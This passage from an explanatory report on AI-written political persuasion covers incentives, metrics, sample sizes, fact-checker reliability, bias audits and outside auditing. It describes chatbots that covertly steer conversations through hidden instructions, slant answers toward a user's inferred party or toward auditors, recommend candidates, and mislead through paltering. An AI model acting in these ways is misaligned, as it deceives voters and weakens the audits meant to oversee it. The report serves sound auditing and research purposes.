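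Participants only imagined the conversation, and they might judge a real one differently. The descriptions also disclosed that the campaign was using AI or trying to persuade, so the results show how much such disclosure might hurt a campaign.

### Does competition defeat restraint?

A developer who restrains its assistant may simply lose users to a developer who doesn't. Communicators face similar pressure from their rivals. Suppose the campaigner and the car-park owners can each send an honest letter, which moves readers 5 points, or a misleading one, which moves them 7. If the effects add together, the net shift toward the charge is:

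| | Car-park owners send an honest letter | Car-park owners send a misleading letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Campaigner sends an honest letter** | 0 | −2 |
| **Campaigner sends a misleading letter** | +2 | 0 |

Each side gains 2 points by misleading people, whatever the other side does. If both do it, neither gains anything and readers receive two misleading letters.

Campaigns look for ways around restrictions. In January 2024, OpenAI cut off the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. The group planned to try again with an open-source alternative, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. In the 2026 campaign, 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, and two said in their filings that they had used it for advertising,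 according to a Washington Post report cited by Slashdot. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, told the Post that people on the left were asking why they shouldn't use AI if the right does.

Political customers seem to matter little to OpenAI's revenue, however. The largest political spender in the Post's analysis, the Republican National Committee, had paid it roughly $9,700. A company that sells chatbots only to campaigns has much more revenue at stake. Some critics still suspected commercial motives when OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion risks through its terms of service instead of testing for them before release. Oren Etzioni, who used to lead the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that one has to wonder whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Another researcher told Fortune that relying on terms of service seemed reasonable and that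 persuasion risk is hard to evaluate before release.

The competition argument is stronger against OpenAI's broad ban than against a rule requiring true claims. Removing false claims would probably make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive, and few campaigns would change providers for that. A campaign that can't use ChatGPT for email at all has a much stronger reason to switch, and it may end up with a model that has no accuracy requirement.

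Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because it penalizes campaigns that are honest about using AI. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told the Post that people use AI to write their emails, advertisements and scripts but nobody is going to admit it. Mandatory disclosure would remove the advantage of hiding AI use, though readers still couldn't tell from a label whether the message is true. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that rules in the US, the EU and the UK are moving toward requiring disclosure.

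Letting users choose their assistant doesn't solve the problem either. The user is the campaigner, and her choice doesn't protect the people she misleads. Even if they decline to talk to her chatbot, they can't choose which assistant writes the letters they receive.

Common rules could change the incentives. If the penalty for a misleading letter, such as a fine or a published correction, outweighs the 2 points the letter gains, honesty becomes the better choice for both sides. Such rules would have to apply to communicators as well as to AI companies, since a campaign can run an open model itself. Enforcement is difficult. More than 30 American states limit deepfakes in campaigns, but many have few resources to enforce these laws, and some laws face constitutional challenges. A rule against false prices or undisclosed chatbots at least gives a regulator something definite to check, while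 a rule against contempt would be much vaguer and would restrict far more legitimate speech.

### Three arrangements for the congestion charge

The campaigner's assistant could follow her instructions on everything legal. It could apply fixed limits, such as no false claims, no misleading omissions and no invented identities, and otherwise argue as hard as she likes. Or its developer could build in a depolarizing aim that operates whatever she asks for. The arrangements would handle her requests differently:

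| Her request | Sender's choice | Fixed limits, free advocacy | Built-in depolarizing aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise "up to 15 minutes" | Writes it | Adds the 4-minute average | May write it, since it insults nobody |
| Claim that only "a selfish few" oppose the charge | Writes it | Removes the false claim, warns her about the insult | Removes the whole sentence |
| Report the councillors' donations from car-park owners | Writes it | Writes it, with correct details | Softens it or leaves it out |
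| Insist on £6 | Writes it | Writes it | May suggest a compromise |

Leaving everything to the sender respects her wishes but gives her readers no protection. The built-in aim protects them from insults, but it may allow a misleading promise and suppress a true story that voters have reason to know. Under fixed limits, she can still call her opponents selfish if she insists. That harms the people she insults, but they can see the insult and hold her responsible for it, whereas most readers can't detect a misleading statistic.

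Fixed limits still give the developer power over political speech, so the developer should publish them and keep them narrow. OpenAI found in a 2025 study that people agreed about 80% of the time with rankings of answers based on its Model Spec, and political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered. Wilson complained to the Post that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. A developer could more easily defend a rule about accuracy to both camps than defend that distinction.

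Some communicators have good reason to choose depolarization as their aim. A city consulting residents about the charge answers to both drivers and bus passengers, so it could openly ask its assistant to describe both positions in terms each side accepts, and nobody would be deceived about the assistant's purpose. The campaigner has no such duty to represent her opponents' position, and an assistant that imposed one without telling her would be serving someone else's aim.

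## How each objective can be measured and audited

Limits on an assistant protect readers only if someone can check whether it follows them. A developer's claim that its assistant is persuasive or depolarizing must also be checkable. Each aim can be written as a formula, but measuring the two requires different evidence.

The persuasive effect is:

> P = Ȳ(message) − Ȳ(control)

Ȳ is a group's average support for the sender's position, from 0 to 100, and the message is randomly assigned. Hackenburg's team also adjusted for each person's initial attitude, which makes the estimate more precise.

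Depolarization, in the affective sense, is:

> D = Ā(control) − Ā(message)

A is a person's affective polarization on the feeling thermometer, and Ā is the group's average. For issue polarization, Ā is instead the distance between the two camps' average positions.

Persuasion within limits is:

> maximize P(y) subject to F(y) = 0, M(y) ≤ m, H(y) ≤ h, L(y) ≤ ℓ

Here y is the draft and F is the number of false claims in it. M is how much the draft misleads readers, which a researcher can measure by quizzing them on key facts and comparing their errors with those of a control group that read nothing. H is how much colder readers feel toward the sender's camp than the control group does. L is the number of positions that the draft drops, changes or adds without the author's agreement. Choosing the limits m, h and ℓ is partly a political decision, but a developer can publish them in advance.

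| | Evidence needed | Who can measure it, and how fast | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (P) | Attitudes of readers and a control group | A survey firm, in days, or months for lasting effects | Pick an issue few people care about and ask right after reading |
| Depolarization (D) | Ratings or positions from both camps | A survey firm, in days, plus a follow-up | Cool people toward their own side, or convert only one side |
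| False claims (F) | The draft and reliable sources | Software in seconds, a fact-checker in hours | Replace false statements with hints |
| Misleading impressions (M) | A list of key facts and a reader quiz | A survey firm, in days | Keep a damaging fact off the list |
| Hostility (H) | Readers' warmth toward the sender's camp | A survey firm in days, or software in seconds as a rough guide | Write polite contempt that software misses |
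| Loss of fidelity (L) | The author's brief or original text | The author, in minutes | Have her approve text she has barely read |

### Scoring the two drafts

Suppose the campaigner's brief told the assistant to support the £6 charge, cite the city's forecast and mention the buses. It wrote the "selfish few" letter and the honest letter. Researchers then show each one to a random group of commuters, with these invented results:

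| | "Selfish few" letter | Honest letter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | 7 | 5 | None |
| Gap between the camps on the charge (50 before) | 43 | 45 | None |
| Commuters' affective polarization (25 before) | 33 | 24 | None |
| False claims | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in readers who overestimate the average time saved (pp) | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Fall in warmth toward the charge's supporters (degrees) | 8 | −1 | 2 |
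| Positions added without the author's agreement | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes persuasion picks the "selfish few" letter. An assistant that minimizes issue polarization picks it too, because the letter that changes commuters' views more also narrows the gap in opinion more. The honest letter scores better only on the measure of affective polarization.

Both letters fail the limits. The first breaks all four. The honest one breaks the fidelity limit because it includes the statement "we are asking the council to exempt streets with no bus nearby", which wasn't in the brief. The assistant can ask the campaigner whether she supports the exemption, or delete the sentence. Either way the honest letter then passes, although it might lose some of its 5 points if the sentence is deleted.

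The quiz also misses omissions that leave readers' mistakes uncorrected. If half of commuters underestimate the annual cost before reading a letter that never mentions the £1,300, and half still do afterward, the letter has misled nobody by this measure. An auditor who wants to penalize such omissions should compare the letter's readers with people who read a neutral summary.

### How many people a test needs

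For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d (80% power).

| | Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
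| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 | About 120 |
| The same conversation once a third of its effect remains | 0.12 | About 1,090 |
| The 2-point difference between the two letters | 0.067 | About 3,500 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | About 13,600 |

The third row is based on an assumed standard deviation of 30 points in support for the charge. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so measuring lasting effects takes many more participants. If 70% of participants answer the follow-up, as in Walter's Ukraine study, a researcher must recruit about 1,560 people per group to end with 1,090.

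Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes reduces the required sample by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between their answers before and after. If ρ is 0.8, the test needs 36% as many people, or about 1,270 per letter and 4,900 per group for the covert chatbot.

A company that wants its chatbot to look harmless can run a study too small to reliably detect a small effect. With 120 people per group and no adjustment, a test would detect an effect of 0.034 only about 6% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate. An auditor should therefore ask what size of effect a study could have detected. In a simple comparison, the covert and ordinary groups in the basic-income experiment (1,422 and 1,106 people) were large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.11 or more.

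The campaigner can't recruit thousands of readers for every letter. A developer could instead test the assistant on a large batch of letters and use a reward model to score individual drafts. The developer would occasionally need to check the model's predictions against real readers, because models tend to overestimate how strongly people will react.

### Do warmer feelings last, and do they matter?

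A depolarization score that is accurate when measured may no longer hold a month later. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), by Derek Holliday and colleagues, combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. For comparison, the *Election 2024 Report* found that after the 2024 US election, Democrats rated other Democrats at 75.9 degrees and Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3, a difference of more than 45 points.

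*Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that Holliday's co-authors still consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool for reducing polarization, though it is hard to scale. Chatbots would make conversation easier to scale, but nearly all the warmth that people gained from talking to an AI partisan that defied expectations was also gone after four weeks or more. A developer who advertises a depolarizing assistant should therefore report both the same-day result and a follow-up at least two weeks later.

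Warmth also may not bring the benefits people hope for. Much of the worry about affective polarization is that people who hate their opponents will tolerate attacks on democracy. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood tested this in five experiments with 12,341 people (*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, 2023). They reduced affective polarization by as much as it had grown over three decades, then looked for effects on political choices, such as how people responded to information about their own representatives in Congress. They found evidence of change only in answers to general questions about interpersonal attitudes, and none in many political outcomes.

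Reducing partisan animosity and reducing support for undemocratic practices seem to need different messages. In the largest comparison of treatments, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2024) tested treatments from academics and practitioners on 32,059 Americans. Many reduced animosity, and showing people sympathetic, relatable individuals with different political beliefs was among the most effective approaches. Correcting misperceptions of what rivals believe and highlighting the threat of democratic collapse worked best for reducing support for undemocratic practices. UCLA Anderson Review's *Reducing Partisan Hostility Can Be Surprisingly Simple* warns that strategies that lower hostility may even harm people's commitment to democratic principles. An assistant trained only on thermometer scores would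 not be rewarded for finding messages that protect democratic attitudes.

These results are all American. In a 2026 experiment in nine democracies, Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues told some participants that political opponents have a lot in common and asked them to list at least three similarities. The University of Bergen reports that this warmed feelings toward opponents by 3 to 10 points, made people less willing to discriminate against them, and strengthened support for democratic principles. The exercise had no effect in the United States. Berntzen concludes that researchers have generalized too readily from America. A developer who wants to promote democratic attitudes should therefore measure them directly where people will use the assistant.

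The campaigner can still use the thermometer for the narrower purpose of checking whether her letter insulted commuters. If they feel 8 degrees colder toward supporters of the charge after reading it, it did, whatever they think about democracy.

### How reliable are automated fact-checkers?

The limit on false claims looks like the easiest to enforce, since software can check a letter before anyone reads it. Most of the accuracy figures from Hackenburg's team depend on such software. To validate it, they had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 messages, and the software's ratings correlated with the professionals' at 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. That is a strong result, but it leaves several things uncertain:

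- A correlation shows whether two raters put messages in a similar order, not whether they give similar scores. Software that scored everything 15 points too high would have the same correlation, but it would push many inaccurate claims over the 50-point line that the study used to define accuracy.
- Hackenburg and colleagues chose messages whose accuracy ranged evenly from 0 to 100, although the average across the study was 77. A wide range raises the correlation, because a thoroughly false message is easy to tell from a true one.
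- They compared average scores for whole messages, so mistakes about individual claims could cancel out. A filter that deletes single claims needs each verdict to be right.
- All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the software was another version of GPT-4o. The test says little about GPT-4.5 or the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell further under the information prompt.

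Later work suggests that automatic checkers are better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people reviewed 300 claims that software had labelled. Of the claims they agreed on, they confirmed 97% of the software's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

At those rates, if the software rejected 7 of the 22 claims in a chatbot conversation, 2 or 3 of the rejected claims would be sound, and probably at most one of the 15 accepted claims would be wrong. Deleting all 7 would therefore remove some good arguments, so a developer with limited staff should have people review the rejections. The audited claims came from biographies and general questions, so error rates for political claims may differ.

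This weakness could also affect the tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy. The information prompt asked for facts that the listener was unlikely to know, and obscure facts are probably harder to confirm online. Some of the measured fall in accuracy may therefore come from true claims that the software couldn't verify.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. They found that in 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A rule of "no false claims" therefore needs an appeal procedure and a policy for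 claims that are nearly right.

Even a perfect checker would approve "up to 15 minutes", because no sentence in the letter states the false belief that the reader infers. To catch such paltering, a checker needs either the facts the letter leaves out or readers' reports of what they believe after reading it.

### Testing for political slant

An assistant that serves many campaigns could stay within every limit in each letter it helps write and still help one side more than the other. Developers test for this by giving a model matching requests from opposite sides.

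Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might request an essay in favour of a policy and the other an essay against it. Another model grades whether both replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models.

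The judge was itself a Claude model. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, some of the disagreements arose because GPT-5 passed pairs in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A model that politely avoids arguing for one side could get a good score from such a judge.

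Even-handedness is also separate from accuracy. If the assistant writes an equally misleading letter for the car-park owners, it treats both campaigns the same but misinforms the readers of both letters.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with each topic phrased five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI grader checks replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI recognizes that a reply can be slanted even when every fact in it is correct, so the test is meant to catch slant that fact-checking would miss.

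OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes conversations about recipes and computer code, and OpenAI says it partly reflects how rare slanted political questions are, so it doesn't measure how often political answers are biased. The test also leaves out web search, where the sources can introduce slant. In an audit by the company NewsGuard, 48.2% of 168 chatbot answers about elections cited partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

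Both developers' tests measure how a model answers a user it has no information about. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers tested the answers real users get. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) and were not told whether memory was on.

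Asking twice without memory matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even when memory is off. If two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points, and answers with and without memory differ by 0.6, only 0.1 points are due to memory. The average effect was about that size, or 0.12 standard deviations. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. The sources and tone hardly differed, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized.

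This average is small and the results are preliminary, but individual answers could change a lot. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with memory on. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice in the Princeton audit made such a recommendation, and a test without memory would have missed both. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, also reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong.

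The questions and the apparent questioner affect the results too. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire for such audits, is so unbalanced that a model would score as right-leaning if it mildly agreed with every statement. Models also adapt to whoever seems to be asking, so the paper recommends repeating each test with different identities for the questioner. Auditors can also ask users how slanted they find a model's answers. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that people overwhelmingly perceive some popular models as left-leaning and that a small change to the prompt can make many models more neutral. Perceived slant matters for trust, but people may perceive slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

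### What an outsider can check

A regulator, journalist or rival campaign usually can't see how a company trained its assistant. They can still learn a good deal from what it writes:

1. Write two briefs, one for the charge and one against it, with the same city forecast attached to both.
2. Submit each brief many times through ordinary accounts with different histories, and save the replies with their dates.
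3. Check every claim against the forecast, and count how often each side's letters leave out facts that hurt their case.
4. Show a random selection of letters to readers from both camps, quiz them, and compare their attitudes and warmth with a control group's.
5. Repeat the test regularly.

Testing through ordinary accounts matters because many audits use an API, the interface through which software queries a model directly. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that such results may not hold for the product people use. Audits also need to be repeated because companies often update models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, and results from before an update are weak evidence about the updated model.

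An auditor can't infer the training objective from the letters. An assistant that learned to be honest may write the same things as one that learned only to persuade but has a good filter. The two could behave very differently in a language or on a subject that the filter handles badly. To tell them apart in advance, the auditor needs the company's training records, or at least tests in many unusual settings.

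Hidden instructions are also hard to find from outside. In the basic-income experiment, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. At that rate, an auditor who chatted like an ordinary user would need about 87 conversations for a 95% chance of encountering it, and a single mention wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it. Asking about basic income directly would be much faster, but only if the auditor already suspected that topic. If a rule made campaigns and public bodies hand over their chatbots' instructions on request, an auditor could read them in a few minutes instead.

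Letters are easier to audit than conversations because any recipient can keep a copy. The company or campaign holds the records of its chatbot's conversations, which may contain private details about voters. Princeton's researchers dealt with this by letting participants read every answer and hide any part before sharing it. The same method would work for the campaigner's website chatbot if enough of the commuters who used it agreed to take part.
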